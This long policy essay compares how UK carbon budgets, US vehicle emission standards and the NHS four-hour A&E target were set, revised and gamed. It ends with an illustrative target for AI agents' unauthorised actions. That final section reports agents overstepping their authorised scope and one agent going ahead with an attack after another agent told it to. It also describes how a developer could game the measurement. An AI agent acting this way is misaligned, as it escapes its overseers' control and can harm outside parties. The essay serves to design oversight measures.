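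The Act created the Climate Change Committee, an independent body made up largely of academics, to recommend the level of each budget. The committee must also report to Parliament every year on the country's progress, how much more it needs, and whether it is likely to meet its budgets. The government must reply by 15 October. In 2023 ministers had to make a formal order to extend that deadline by sixteen days. Anthropic, by comparison, postponed one of its safety goals by four and a half months with an entry in a log.

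Britain's Climate Change Act imposes no fine if the country exceeds a carbon budget. The minister must explain the failure to Parliament and publish proposals for making up the excess in later periods. The courts have been stricter about the government's plans for meeting its budgets. The High Court ruled these plans unlawful in 2022 and again in 2024, and ministers had to write new ones. Enforcing plans this way is useful when a target is years away, because a judge can examine an inadequate plan before the government misses the target.

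### The legal tests for changing a target

The grounds for changing a target depend on which target it is and how close it is:

- A minister may change the 2050 percentage after significant developments in climate science, or in European or international law or policy. The only other occasion is when the Act's coverage expands to new gases or to international transport.
- A minister may amend a budget for a future period only if there have been "significant changes affecting the basis" of the earlier decision.
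- Once the period has begun, only changes since it began count.
- Nobody may amend a budget after the period has ended, and nobody may revoke one after the deadline for setting it.

The same procedure applies to loosening a target and tightening it. The minister must obtain the committee's advice, which is published, and consider the views of the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Parliament must then approve the change. A minister who departs from the advice must publish reasons before the vote. The EU and California, by contrast, require AI developers to explain a change to a safety framework only after they have made it.

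The test for changing the 2050 target is much stricter than the test for changing a budget. The cost of reaching net zero is not a ground for changing the target, so a minister who considers it unaffordable has to ask Parliament for a new law. When setting a budget, however, ministers must consider the economy, public spending, fuel poverty and the competitiveness of industry, so a deep enough recession might well change "the basis" of the decision. The budget test also depends on how matters appear to the minister. A court could overturn an unreasonable judgment, but it would probably not replace a defensible one with its own.

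### The review of the fourth budget

The only serious attempt to loosen a budget came soon after the Act passed. The coalition government set the fourth budget in June 2011 on the condition that it would review the budget in 2014 and might loosen it if Britain was cutting emissions faster than the rest of Europe (UK Parliament, *No justification for review of carbon budgets*). The chancellor, George Osborne, wanted slower cuts in the 2020s, according to Webster's *Can the government legally change the fourth carbon budget?* (2013).

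The committee gave its advice in two parts. In November 2013 the Committee on Climate Change (2013), as it was then called, found no significant change in the science or in international circumstances. A month later, having also considered the economic case, it advised in *CCC concludes that there is no basis to change the fourth carbon budget* (2013) that the budget "should not and cannot be changed" under the Act. It thought circumstances, if anything, supported a tighter budget, but it wanted to wait until the EU had settled its own plans.

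The government kept the budget. Carbon Brief, a specialist climate publication, quotes the energy secretary, Ed Davey, as saying that "the evidence does not support amending the budget". The legal test evidently helped him. Osborne had to show that something had changed since 2011, not just that slower cuts would be cheaper, and the official adviser had just reported that nothing had. But Davey, who belonged to the smaller party in the coalition, supported the budget regardless of the test. A minister who shared Osborne's view might have interpreted the same evidence differently and accepted the risk of a court case.

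The review also created three years of uncertainty, because anyone planning a power station knew that the government might loosen the limits for the 2020s. Any scheduled review creates some doubt of this kind, but the 2011 condition made it worse by indicating in advance which way ministers expected to move.

### Raising the final target without the stages

In June 2019, on the committee's advice, Parliament raised the 2050 emissions reduction target from 80 to 100 per cent. The budgets already in force stayed the same, although the government had set them to meet the 80 per cent target.

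As a result, the stages no longer lead smoothly to the final target. The annual average falls by 44 per cent, from 345 in the fifth budget to 193 in the sixth, even though the sixth covers more. Britain also pledged under the Paris Agreement to cut emissions by 68 per cent between 1990 and 2030, the middle year of the fifth budget. Betts-Davies, Barrett and colleagues (2024), in *Targets for effective climate mitigation governance in the UK*, calculate that the fifth budget allows annual emissions 22 per cent above the pledged level, so a government could stay within the legal cap and still miss the pledge.

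Ministers could have tightened both budgets, because a stricter final target is surely a significant change in the basis of the earlier decisions. The committee has instead repeatedly advised them to cut emissions by more than the budgets require. Leaving the budgets unchanged may have reassured firms, but it also left two stages that no longer constrain anybody much. The Act does not require whoever changes a final target to reconsider the stages leading up to it and publish the result. Such a rule would have dealt with this problem.

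### Why Britain met its early budgets

Britain has met all three completed carbon budgets and beat the last two by about 15 per cent. Much of that success had little to do with climate policy. Gabbatiss (2024), in *UK emissions could rise by 15%*, reports the committee's finding that about half the surplus in the third budget came from a tighter limit than expected in the EU's emissions trading system. Most of the rest came from a weak economy and reduced travel during the pandemic.

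Until the end of 2020, power stations and large factories in Britain took part in the EU system, which capped their emissions and let them trade permits. For those sites, the British accounts used Britain's share of the EU cap instead of actual emissions, because a British factory that emitted less could sell its spare permits to one in Poland. When the government set the third carbon budget in 2009, it expected that share to be larger than it turned out to be. The smaller share left nearly 200 million tonnes of room in the budget, which ministers could let cars and gas boilers use without adopting any new policy.

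Net emissions from British territory over the five years were 2,141 million tonnes. Adjustments for emissions trading added 11 million tonnes, which reduced the surplus from 403 million to 391 million. The surplus reflected a real fall in emissions rather than an accounting trick, but the cap had been a poor guide to what the government needed to do.

The effect of the economy is harder to isolate. A committee progress report excerpted by Policy Commons cites an estimate that a 1 per cent change in GDP changes emissions by about 0.3 per cent. If the economy had been 10 per cent smaller in those years than planners expected in 2009, emissions would have been about 3 per cent lower, a difference of some 65 million tonnes, or a sixth of the surplus.

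The economy does not explain all of Britain's progress. Almost half of the reduction in emissions since 2008 came from electricity supply, and coal power ended in 2024. The budgets exclude emissions from making imported goods, but these have stayed roughly flat since about 2008, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the seventh budget. Britain therefore did not achieve its cuts by moving factories abroad.

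### Carrying a surplus forward

The Act allows a government to carry any surplus forward to the next budget. The government can also borrow up to 1 per cent of the next budget. To meet the fourth budget, for example, ministers could borrow at most 17 million tonnes from the fifth, or about two weeks of national emissions.

The tight limit on borrowing is easy to defend, since a government could otherwise keep postponing emissions cuts to the next period. Carrying a surplus forward is meant to reward early action. It reverses the ratchet effect, because a good result makes the next target easier instead of harder. But it rewards luck equally, and most of the surplus so far has come from luck.

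The government has shown more restraint here than the law required. In 2019 it carried 88 million tonnes forward from the second budget to the third, ignoring the committee's advice for the first time. It later confirmed that it would not use those tonnes, according to the Climate Change Committee's *Future emissions targets must not be loosened* (2024). In 2024 ministers asked whether they could carry forward the third-budget surplus of 391 million tonnes. That would have enlarged the fourth budget by a fifth and, as Gabbatiss reports, allowed emissions to rise about 15 per cent above their 2022 level. The committee gave "unequivocal" advice against it, and the energy secretary, Claire Coutinho, decided to carry nothing forward.

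Betts-Davies and colleagues would abolish transfers between budgets. A less drastic rule would let ministers carry forward only the part of a surplus that the committee attributes to policy. The committee already makes rough estimates of this kind, though they would become more contentious if millions of tonnes depended on them.

### The committee's supporting measures

Britain has been comfortably on track by the headline measure for eighteen years, so the committee's supporting measures matter more. The committee tracks quantities such as electric car sales, the number of heat pumps and wind farm capacity, and judges whether the government's policies are likely to deliver what its plans assume.

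The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) reports faster progress on some measures than on others. Nearly one in four new cars sold in 2025 was electric, in line with the government's plans, but electric vans were behind schedule at 9.5 per cent of sales. About 52,000 heat pumps were installed in existing homes, 7 per cent more than in 2024. The government expects roughly 250,000 a year by 2030, which would require growth of 37 per cent every year. If growth stayed at 7 per cent, there would be about 73,000 installations in 2030. Installations grew by 56 per cent in 2024, so the higher rate is not impossible.

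The committee also sorts the cuts needed for the 2030 pledge by how believable the plans for them are.

| Assessment | Share of the cuts needed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Credible plans | 44% | Renewable power, electric cars |
| Some risks | 15% | Cleaner lorries, peatland restoration |
| Significant risks | 19% | Home heating beyond existing grants, farming |
| Insufficient plans | 4% | Heating in public buildings, much of industry |
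| No plan | 17% | The government's own pathway falls short |

These categories give a much earlier warning than the budgets do. The fourth budget is on course and the committee considers the policies for the fifth credible, but emissions would have to fall almost twice as fast to meet the 2030 pledge. The scores depend on judgment, and the committee warns against comparing this year's percentages with last year's because it now measures them against a new government plan.

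That new plan, published in October 2025, shows a limit of the Act, which makes carbon budgets hard to loosen but not the policies for meeting them. The plan projects slower emissions cuts in transport and buildings than the one it replaced. Ministers could weaken the plan by publishing another one, but to loosen a carbon budget by the same amount they would have needed evidence of significant change, the committee's advice and a vote in Parliament. The Act's drafters probably intended this difference.

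### The seventh budget and the proposals to repeal the Act

The procedure ran as designed for the seventh budget. The committee recommended a cut of 87 per cent by 2040, as Carbon Brief's *Reducing emissions 87% by 2040 would help ‘cut household costs by £1,400’* (2025) reported in February 2025. A committee of MPs examined the advice and published its own report in March 2026. Miliband proposed the recommended figure on 2 June, and the Commons approved it on 24 June by 332 votes to 94, according to Argus Media's *UK to set in law GHG cuts of 87pc over 1990-2042* (2026). The legal deadline was 30 June.

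Only a handful of MPs opposed the Act in 2008, but the budget drew 94 votes against. Holder reports in *'A decisive moment'* that the Conservatives and Reform UK both voted against it. The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised in October 2025 to repeal the Act and replace it with a strategy for cheap and reliable energy. Theresa May, a former Conservative leader whose government had adopted net zero, called this a catastrophic mistake. Reform UK also wants to abandon net zero, and its deputy leader at the time, Richard Tice, warned wind farm developers in 2025 that a Reform government would try to cancel new subsidy contracts.

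The seventh budget period starts in 2038, and Britain must hold at least two general elections before then. The Act's tests restrict ministers but not Parliament, which can repeal the whole Act by a simple majority. The budgets may therefore have lasted this long because the main parties agreed on them, and the revision rules may never have faced real pressure. The fourth-budget review suggests that the rules have some effect of their own, but it is only one case.

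### The American midterm evaluation

In October 2012 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued joint standards for cars and light trucks in model years 2017 to 2025. The EPA limited greenhouse gas emissions per mile, and NHTSA set matching standards for fuel economy. The EPA expected new vehicles to average 163 grams of carbon dioxide a mile by 2025, equivalent to 54.5 miles per gallon.

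The agencies had forecast that average but did not require it. A carmaker's emissions limit depends on the size of the vehicles it sells, so the limit rises when buyers choose bigger ones. By July 2016 cheap petrol had pushed sales towards trucks, and the agencies expected an average of only about 51 miles per gallon under the same standards.

The EPA wrote a midterm evaluation into its 2012 regulation because nobody could predict fuel prices or battery costs thirteen years ahead. By 1 April 2018 the head of the agency had to decide whether the limits for 2022 to 2025 were still "appropriate". The decision had to take into account factors including technology, cost, safety and the effect on the car industry. The regulation also required a draft technical report, public comment and a detailed explanation. If the limits were no longer appropriate, the agency had to begin writing new ones, which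 could be stricter or looser. Carmakers had wanted such a review, and including it helped persuade thirteen of them to support the standards.

This was a more detailed revision rule than most AI developers have, but it had three gaps. It set a deadline for the decision but no earliest date. It didn't require anything to have changed since 2012. It also didn't require advice from an independent body.

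A technical report in July 2016 found that carmakers could meet the EPA's emissions standards for cars mostly with better petrol engines. Three weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election that November, the EPA proposed to keep the standards. It confirmed them on 12 January 2017, eight days before President Obama left office and nearly fifteen months before the deadline for its review. The technical case was reasonably strong. The EPA estimated that the standards would cost about $875 per vehicle, which buyers would more than recover through fuel savings. But carmakers complained that the agency had rushed the decision, and the timing made it easy for the next administration to treat it as political.

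The new administration reopened the evaluation in March 2017. On 2 April 2018 the EPA's new head, Scott Pruitt, withdrew the January decision and declared the standards inappropriate. He cited low fuel prices and weak demand for electric cars, both of which the agency had already considered. Two heads of the agency had thus applied the same regulation to much the same evidence and reached opposite conclusions. California and other states sued, but in October 2019 a federal appeals court dismissed the case because Pruitt's decision had not changed any standard, only started the process of writing a new one. The evidence the regulation required was therefore of little use in challenging the decision at that stage.

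### Four rules in fourteen years

The EPA then rewrote its limits three times before abolishing them.

| EPA decision | Model years | Improvement required each year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2012 | 2017–2025 | 5% for cars; 3.5% for light trucks up to 2021, then 5% |
| April 2020 | 2021–2026 | 1.5% |
| December 2021 | 2023–2026 | About 10%, 5%, 7% and 10% in successive years |
| April 2024 | 2027–2032 | About 11% on average |
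| February 2026 | All | None |

The 2020 rule did not go as far as an earlier proposal, which would have frozen the standards at their 2020 level. The agencies estimated that the rule's net benefit to society was close to zero, and either positive or negative depending on the discount rate they used.

In February 2026 the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and repealed all of the vehicle standards, which depended on that finding. It argued mainly that the Clean Air Act had never given it the power to regulate vehicles to address global climate change. This made the state of the technology, which the midterm evaluation had examined at length, irrelevant. Environmental groups and several states challenged the repeal in court.

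Suppose a carmaker's limit for cars stood at 100 in model year 2020. The limit for 2025 would have been 77 under the 2012 rule but 93 under the 2020 rule. The 2021 rule, which took over in 2023, brought the 2025 limit back to within a point of the original path. A carmaker that had kept to the 2012 plan would have been in about the right place, while one that had planned for the 2020 rule would have had to make up fifteen points in three model years. Carmakers can also buy and save credits, which makes such jumps easier to manage, and the later percentages used here are averages for cars and trucks together. The repeal then removed the advantage of having kept to the 2012 plan.

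In 2019 BMW, Ford, Honda and Volkswagen agreed with California to cut their vehicles' emissions by 3.7 per cent a year whatever the federal government decided. They accepted more than twice the rate that the 2020 rule would require in exchange for a standard they could plan around. Other large carmakers, including General Motors and Toyota, backed the federal government in its dispute with California, so carmakers evidently differed in how much they valued certainty.

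### What each system offered firms

| | British carbon budgets | American vehicle standards |
|---|---|---|
| Who may revise | A minister, with Parliament's approval | The EPA, after public comment |
| Independent advice | Compulsory and public | Not required |
| Evidence needed | Significant change since the decision | A reasoned explanation |
| Notice before the first year | About 12 years (less for the first three) | About 4 years in 2012, then between a few months and 2 years |
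| Whom the target binds | The government | Carmakers |

The last row is a reason for caution. A carbon budget places no direct requirements on companies, so it is easier to leave alone than a rule that makes next year's cars more expensive. British rules for firms have been less stable than the budgets. In September 2023 the government postponed the end of new petrol car sales from 2030 to 2035, and in 2025 its successor restored the 2030 date, but the carbon budgets stayed the same both times.

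When Parliament passed the seventh budget, Nigel Topping, chair of the Climate Change Committee, welcomed the "long-term certainty" it gave businesses and investors, in the committee's *Response to Parliament passing the Seventh Carbon Budget into law*. The budget does make the direction of policy certain, as long as the Act survives. But *Fairness Must Drive Seventh Carbon Budget Plans, MPs Tell Government*, from Business News Wales, describes a warning by MPs on the Environmental Audit Committee that contradictory decisions, such as a new charge per mile for electric cars, make net zero look like a "conditional ambition". A firm deciding whether to build a heat pump factory needs to know about grants and electricity prices in 2028 more than about total emissions in 2040.

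Britain nevertheless did better at building each decision on the previous one, because the minister had to show what had changed. American law left this open, so each administration could start again from its own view of costs and benefits. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that an agency changing its policy must give good reasons for the new policy but need not show that they are better than the reasons for the old one.

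### Whether governments should be free to reverse a target

One can reasonably argue that the American system worked as a democracy should. Trump had promised voters looser rules and then delivered them, whereas a target that survives every election may last only because voters have no way to remove it. In a 1983 case about the repeal of a car safety standard, Justice William Rehnquist wrote that a change of administration is a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reappraise the costs and benefits of its rules.

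The British Act is open to this criticism too. The Commons approved net zero in 2019 after a ninety-minute debate and without a formal vote. MPs can accept or reject a carbon budget but cannot amend it. Many of the people who will pay for the 2040 target are too young to vote today, and they may have better uses for the money. If the country's priorities change, it seems wrong that a minister should have to pretend the science has changed in order to revise the target.

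Carbon dioxide, however, stays in the atmosphere for centuries, and the people who will live with it cannot vote today either. Each reversal also wastes money that firms spent in good faith. These are reasons to make a target hard to change, but they don't justify making it impossible, and the British Act does not try to. A government that wants to abandon net zero can put a repeal bill before Parliament, defend it in public and win a vote. The EPA's repeal involved public comment but no vote in Congress. The British route puts more obstacles in a government's way and makes more elected people answer for the result.

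Governments can be free to reverse a target and still give firms notice. If a government elected in 2029 cancelled Britain's seventh carbon budget in 2030, firms would have about eight years before the budget period began. The EPA's repeal, by contrast, applied to cars already in showrooms.

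## Emergency waiting-time targets in English hospitals

Managers of English hospitals could lose their jobs if their hospitals missed the four-hour target for emergency departments, whereas a British carbon budget binds a government. The four-hour target therefore gives better evidence of how people behave under a strong headline measure. A visit meets the target if the hospital admits the patient to a ward, transfers them elsewhere or sends them home within four hours of arrival. Since 2000, governments have raised the required share of such visits in stages, lowered it, added other measures alongside it and, after hospitals had missed it for years, started again from a lower level.

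### Stars, dismissals and fines

The National Health Service (NHS) treats patients free of charge, and for decades it rationed care by making them wait. In its NHS Plan of 2000, the government promised that by the end of 2004 nobody would spend more than four hours in an accident and emergency department (A&E). It set an interim target of 90 per cent of patients for March 2003. It later lowered the final target from 100 to 98 per cent because some patients need to stay longer for good clinical reasons. The 98 per cent target took effect in December 2004.

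The government enforced this and other targets through star ratings, a system academics called "targets and terror". From 2001 to 2005, it published an annual rating of zero to three stars for each NHS trust (an organisation that runs hospitals or another service, such as ambulances). Each rating drew on about 50 kinds of target and centred on a small set of key targets (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *What's measured is what matters*). Managers of highly rated trusts gained more freedom from central control, and managers of poorly rated ones risked dismissal.

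The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in A&E fell quickly, from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent between April and June 2004, although more people were attending.

The star ratings ended in 2005, but managers' jobs still depended on the target, and fines came later. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) reports that in any week of 2011–12 when a hospital fell below the required share, by then 95 per cent, it paid about $300 for every patient who had stayed too long. This was more than twice what it earned from an average A&E patient. If a department saw 2,000 patients in a week, it paid nothing for 100 late patients, but the 101st brought a fine of about $30,300, and each one after that added about $300. In practice the incentive was probably smoother, because hospital staff told the researchers that they aimed for the highest share they could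 reach every day.

### England compared with Scotland

The best test of the English system comes from planned operations. In 1999 a new administration in Edinburgh took over Scotland's health service, and its policies diverged from England's. England lowered its maximum wait for admission by three months every year, from 18 months in March 2001 to six in March 2005, and threatened the jobs of managers who exceeded the limit. Scotland kept an existing guarantee of 12 months, did little to enforce it and published no waiting times for individual hospitals.

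Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, subtracted the change in Scotland's share of long waits between 1997–98 and 2003–04 from the change in England's. As in the road safety studies, this removes trends common to both countries. The share of people on the list who had waited more than six months fell by 6 to 9 percentage points more in England, depending on the data. The 6-point figure is about a fifth of the June 1997 level. The share who had waited more than 12 months fell by only 2 to 3 points more on the more cautious data, but so few people waited that long that this was a cut of about 60 per cent.

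The method assumes that waits in the two countries would have moved in parallel without the policy. Propper and colleagues found no sign of different trends before 1999. The effect was smaller but still present when they allowed for differences in spending, staffing or population health. They could not separate the effect of the targets from the effect of the threats to managers' jobs, because England introduced both together.

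Their data also show how exclusions can make a figure look better. In December 2002 Scotland left 28 per cent of its waiting patients out of the published statistics, for instance because they had turned down a date or doctors considered them a low priority. Scotland appeared to meet its guarantee but would have missed it under English counting rules.

A follow-up study found no sign in death or readmission rates that hospitals had shortened waits by giving worse care, according to the Office of Health Economics (2016).

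### Deaths and the four-hour limit

Gruber and colleagues could not study A&E by comparing places or periods, because the policy started throughout England at once and there were no systematic records of earlier waits. They used the pattern of departure times instead. In 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013, departures spiked very sharply just before four hours. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to stays shorter than 180 minutes and longer than 400, where they assumed the target had no effect, and extended it across the gap. They chose the upper limit so that the extra departures before four hours matched the missing ones afterwards. The difference between the curve and the actual pattern gives the number of patients who left earlier because of the target.

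On this estimate, the target shortened the stay of affected patients by an average of 21 minutes, or 8 per cent. Those who would otherwise have stayed past four hours left 59 minutes sooner. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more people, which raised the government's payments for inpatient care by roughly 5 per cent. The extra patients received little treatment on the wards, so doctors probably admitted many of them only to meet the target. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14 per cent among the affected patients, and the reduction after a year was 3 per cent.

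To estimate the target's effect on deaths, the researchers had to allow for patients who stay longer tending to be sicker. Suppose that 80 of every 100 patients who leave in the hour before the limit would have left then without the target, and that 2 per cent of them would die within a month. The other 20 would have left later, and 4 per cent of them would die. If the target changed when patients left but not their care, the death rate for that hour would be 2.4 per cent. If the actual rate is 2.06 per cent, the target has reduced deaths among these patients by 14 per cent.

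For this result, Gruber and colleagues assume that the patients whom staff hurried along were typical of everyone who would have stayed past four hours. If doctors instead chose the least ill, the death rate among patients who left before the limit would look low even if the target had saved nobody. They tested for this using age and other recorded characteristics and found little meaningful difference, but doctors also notice things that hospital records leave out.

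Deaths fell most among the types of patient whose waits had shortened most. The fall did not vary much with how full the wards were, although ward crowding strongly affected how many extra patients doctors admitted. Faster care is therefore a more likely explanation than extra admissions, but in an article for VoxEU the researchers acknowledge that this part of their evidence is not causal. Their estimates hold staffing and technology constant, so they leave out any benefit from the tracking systems and extra staff that hospitals acquired because of the target.

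### Falsified times, shifted effort and real improvement

Bevan and Hood collected evidence of gaming from the same system, and the clearest case involves ambulances. Since 1996, crews had been expected to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some services managed only 40 per cent. In 2002–03 this became a key target for their star ratings, and by the end of that year even the worst service reached nearly 70 per cent. The health inspectorate then examined the exact times and found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" some of them to under eight minutes. The altered records had a spike at eight minutes, whereas the number of responses in an accurate record falls unevenly with time.

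A similar spike in A&E is much weaker evidence of cheating, because a doctor can make a decision when a patient has been waiting for three and a half hours, whereas an ambulance crew has little control over the last few seconds of a journey. Gruber and colleagues checked the last digit of each recorded stay, because each digit should appear about equally often if nobody has invented the times. They concluded that staff had probably miscoded fewer than 1 per cent of records. This check would miss a clerk who took exactly ten minutes off every late patient's recorded time, since the last digit would stay the same. However, 23 per cent of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12, which would be unlikely if rewriting the times had been easy and common.

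Falsification may have been worse in the early years. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 per cent of patients left within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in a national survey said they had. People misjudge how long they have waited, so the 19-point gap doesn't measure dishonesty. The trend in the survey is more useful. The share of patients who said they left within four hours rose by eight points in two years, which suggests that waits did improve, though probably by less than the official figures implied.

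Staff can also shift effort between patients while keeping honest records. Gruber and colleagues found that when many people in a department were approaching the four-hour limit, newly arrived patients who would probably need three to four hours themselves waited longer. They found no such effect on simpler cases. Bevan and Hood cite more harmful examples. Hospitals cancelled operations and brought in extra staff while the government was measuring A&E waits. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of treating them in time, and those ambulances could not answer other calls. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

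This is the multitask problem described in the school kitchen example, where people shift effort from unmeasured work to measured work. Supporting measures can reveal the shift, but different kinds of gaming require different measures.

| How the figure improved | Example | Supporting measure that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False times | Ambulance responses "corrected" to under eight minutes | Random audits of original logs; patient surveys |
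| Changed labels | Trolleys moved into hallways and counted as beds | Number of patients in corridors |
| Waiting moved off the clock | Patients held in ambulances outside A&E | Time taken to hand patients over to the hospital |
| Effort borrowed from other work | Operations cancelled during the measured period | Cancelled operations; A&E results for every week |
| Effort taken from other patients | Eye patients' follow-up appointments delayed | Follow-up delays and records of harm |
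| Admission to stop the clock | More admissions with little treatment afterwards | Short hospital stays without treatment |
| Faster care | Shorter stays and fewer deaths among affected patients | Deaths and return visits within 30 days |

Nobody ran these checks systematically in the early 2000s. In the studies Bevan and Hood cite, between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations had gamed a target, but most of this evidence emerged by chance from separate inquiries, so Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the reported improvement was real. They suspected that ministers did not much want to find out, because an audit might have undermined the reported success. Anthropic has a similar conflict of interest when it grades its own safety goals. Bevan and Hood recommend that an independent body audit the data and keep the timing and method of its checks partly unpredictable. They also recommend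 more visits in person, because staff who dislike what is happening often tell an inspector.

### Many indicators alongside one target

In 2010 a new government cut the four-hour target from 98 to 95 per cent. It regarded the old target as too crude, and in April 2011 it introduced eight clinical quality indicators to give a fuller picture of emergency care. They included the share of patients who left without being seen, unplanned return visits, the time before assessment and treatment, and patients' experience. Several could have revealed gaming of the four-hour target.

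Hospital managers still had good reason to concentrate on the four-hour target, because missing it still brought fines and news coverage. Gruber and colleagues found the spike in data that came entirely from the two years after the new indicators were introduced. They had no comparable data from earlier years, so the spike may have been larger before, but the indicators clearly did not remove it. Adding measures seems to do little to change behaviour while money and the risk of dismissal still depend on one of them.

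The star ratings also combined many measures into one score, so a three-star trust could contain a dangerous department. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care. Publishing the measures separately would at least have given patients a chance to notice a serious failure.

Performance fell after the target was cut to 95 per cent. The share of patients leaving within four hours was about 97 per cent in 2010–11 and 95.7 per cent in 2013–14. Bevan and Hood had warned that organisations exceeding a target have an incentive to let their performance fall towards it. The decline fits that pattern, but it could also have had other causes, since performance kept falling after it dropped below 95 per cent.

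### Missed targets and lower stages

The NHS has not met the standard over a full year since 2013–14, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026). Performance fell to a low of 70.8 per cent in 2022–23 and recovered to 74.9 per cent in 2025–26. The standard in the NHS Constitution, which sets out pledges to patients, is still 95 per cent. Since 2023 NHS England, the body that oversees the service, has set a series of lower interim targets, including the 82 per cent target in its planning framework, which is described in the Nuffield Trust's *A&E waiting times*.

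| Date | Interim target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 76% | 74.3% |
| March 2025 | 78% | 75% |
| March 2026 | 78% | 77.1% |
| 2026–27 | 82% | 76.9% in April 2026 |
| 2028–29 | 85%, averaged over the year | |

Much of the difficulty lies outside A&E, and the managers of an emergency department can do little about it even if they fear for their jobs. Staff cannot admit a patient until a bed is free, and on average 92 per cent of beds were occupied in 2025–26. In April 2026, patients who were well enough to leave but stayed, often because they needed care elsewhere, accounted for 14.7 per cent of all days spent in hospital beds. The number of hospital doctors rose by 34 per cent between 2021 and 2025, but waits did not improve to a similar degree.

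NHS England's 2023 recovery plan tried to address these causes. It achieved many of its supporting aims, such as extra funding for discharging patients and more care at home, but the headline figure rose only a few points. The National Audit Office criticises the plan's aims for focusing on inputs instead of outcomes. In Sweden, by contrast, road deaths fell enough to meet the target although most supporting measures missed theirs.

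The argument for the interim targets is that a department at 71 per cent has little reason to try harder for 95 per cent, but more reason to try for 76, which is within reach. Results have improved every year since the low point. When the NHS missed the 78 per cent target in 2025, NHS England set it again for 2026. NHS England also wants children's A&E departments to return to the full 95 per cent standard within months, according to the charity Patient Safety Learning.

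On the other hand, the NHS has missed all three interim targets that have fallen due, and the published targets stop at 85 per cent, with no date for returning to 95. Performance rose by 4.1 points in the three years to 2025–26 and would have to rise by another 10.1 in the next three to reach 85 per cent. At the recent pace, the NHS would reach 95 per cent in about 2040. The NHS met its separate target for very long waits, but that target is even less demanding. In 2025 NHS England allowed up to 10 per cent of visits to last 12 hours or more, which was about the existing level and three times the level before the pandemic.

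The first three interim targets also applied only to March, which is usually easier than midwinter. In January 2026 the figure was 72.5 per cent, according to NHS Providers (2026), which represents the trusts. NHS England offered hospitals a share of £80 million for good results that March. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *Minor, incentive-driven improvements in A&E performance 'no cause for celebration'* (2026) argues that the scheme fell short. Rewarding a single month's results seems a poor use of money, given what hospitals did during measured periods in the 2000s. But the figure hardly fell in April, so there is little sign that hospitals shifted effort from April to March. The target planned for 2028–29 is an annual average, which will remove the incentive to concentrate effort in one month.

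A change in the mix of patients could still raise that average without speeding up care for the most serious cases. In 2025–26 the major departments handled 17.1 million visits, 60.9 per cent of them in time, while centres for minor injuries and illnesses handled 10.2 million, about 97 per cent of them in time. If these centres had taken another million minor cases at the same speed, the national figure would have risen by about 0.8 points with no improvement in the major departments. Changes in the mix have already raised the figure somewhat. With the 2011–12 mix of visits, the 2025–26 result would have been about 73.4 per cent instead of 74.9. For the national figure to reach 85 per cent with today's mix, the major departments would have to reach about 77 per cent.

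So far the interim targets look like steps towards restoring the old 95 per cent standard rather than abandoning it, because performance is rising and that standard is still in force. But a staged target needs a date for its final stage, and without one 85 per cent could easily become the permanent standard. NHS England should either publish a date for reaching 95 per cent or ask independent clinicians whether a lower level would be safe. It should also set a separate target for the major departments.

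## A worked example: a target for unauthorised actions by AI agents

English hospitals had a clear headline measure, but nobody systematically checked how much of the reported improvement was real. An AI developer could build such checks into a target from the start. The target described here is an illustration, not any company's policy, and a real developer would have to set its own levels, dates and limits.

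This example concerns AI agents that take actions nobody authorised. In 2026 OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model partly because it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", in the words of the company's head of safety systems, quoted in *The Agent Knew* (2026). A public target would set a numerical threshold before anyone knew which models would meet it.

### The headline measure

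The headline measure is the share of monitored agent runs that contain an action outside the authorised scope. A run is everything one agent and any agents it launches do on one assigned task.

The developer defines the scope in a permission list of the type Chan and colleagues propose. The list specifies what agents may do freely and what needs a person's approval, and anything not on it needs approval. Another agent's approval doesn't count. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, an agent that had doubted whether it should continue went ahead after another agent told it to.

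Small differences in instructions can greatly change the result. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, overstepped in none of the test scenarios when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, and in 17.1 per cent when the researchers removed that statement. Adding the statement to every prompt would be a real improvement, but a developer could instead add it only to the runs that will be measured. To prevent this, an outside judge draws the sample after the runs have finished. If the developer's agents complete 3 million runs in half a year, the judge might draw 30,000.

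The sample keeps the same mix of work each time, say 90 per cent research and coding, 5 per cent tasks set during training and 5 per cent capability tests. Otherwise the developer could lower the rate by adding easy work. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested three models in three situations that could prompt unauthorised actions. The rates ranged from 1 to 94 per cent, and the situation affected them more than the model did.

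An average can also hide one bad model. Suppose a new model oversteps in 1 run in 200 and accounts for a tenth of all runs, while the older models overstep in 1 run in 5,000. The overall rate is about 1 in 1,470, which is within a limit of 1 in 1,000, although the new model's rate is five times that limit. The developer should therefore publish the results for each model as well.

| Severity | Definition | Example |
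|---|---|---|
| Minor | Stays within the assigned project, and staff can easily undo it | Editing a file the agent was told to leave alone |
| Significant | Uses access nobody gave the agent, affects other people's work, or hides what it did | Finishing a task under a colleague's account |
| Serious | Reaches people or systems outside the company, or disables a safeguard | Interfering with another company's website |

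Lim and Neo score how far the agent went beyond its task separately from how much the action mattered, while these classes combine the two. All three classes count towards the headline figure, because excluding minor actions would give reviewers a reason to call doubtful cases minor.

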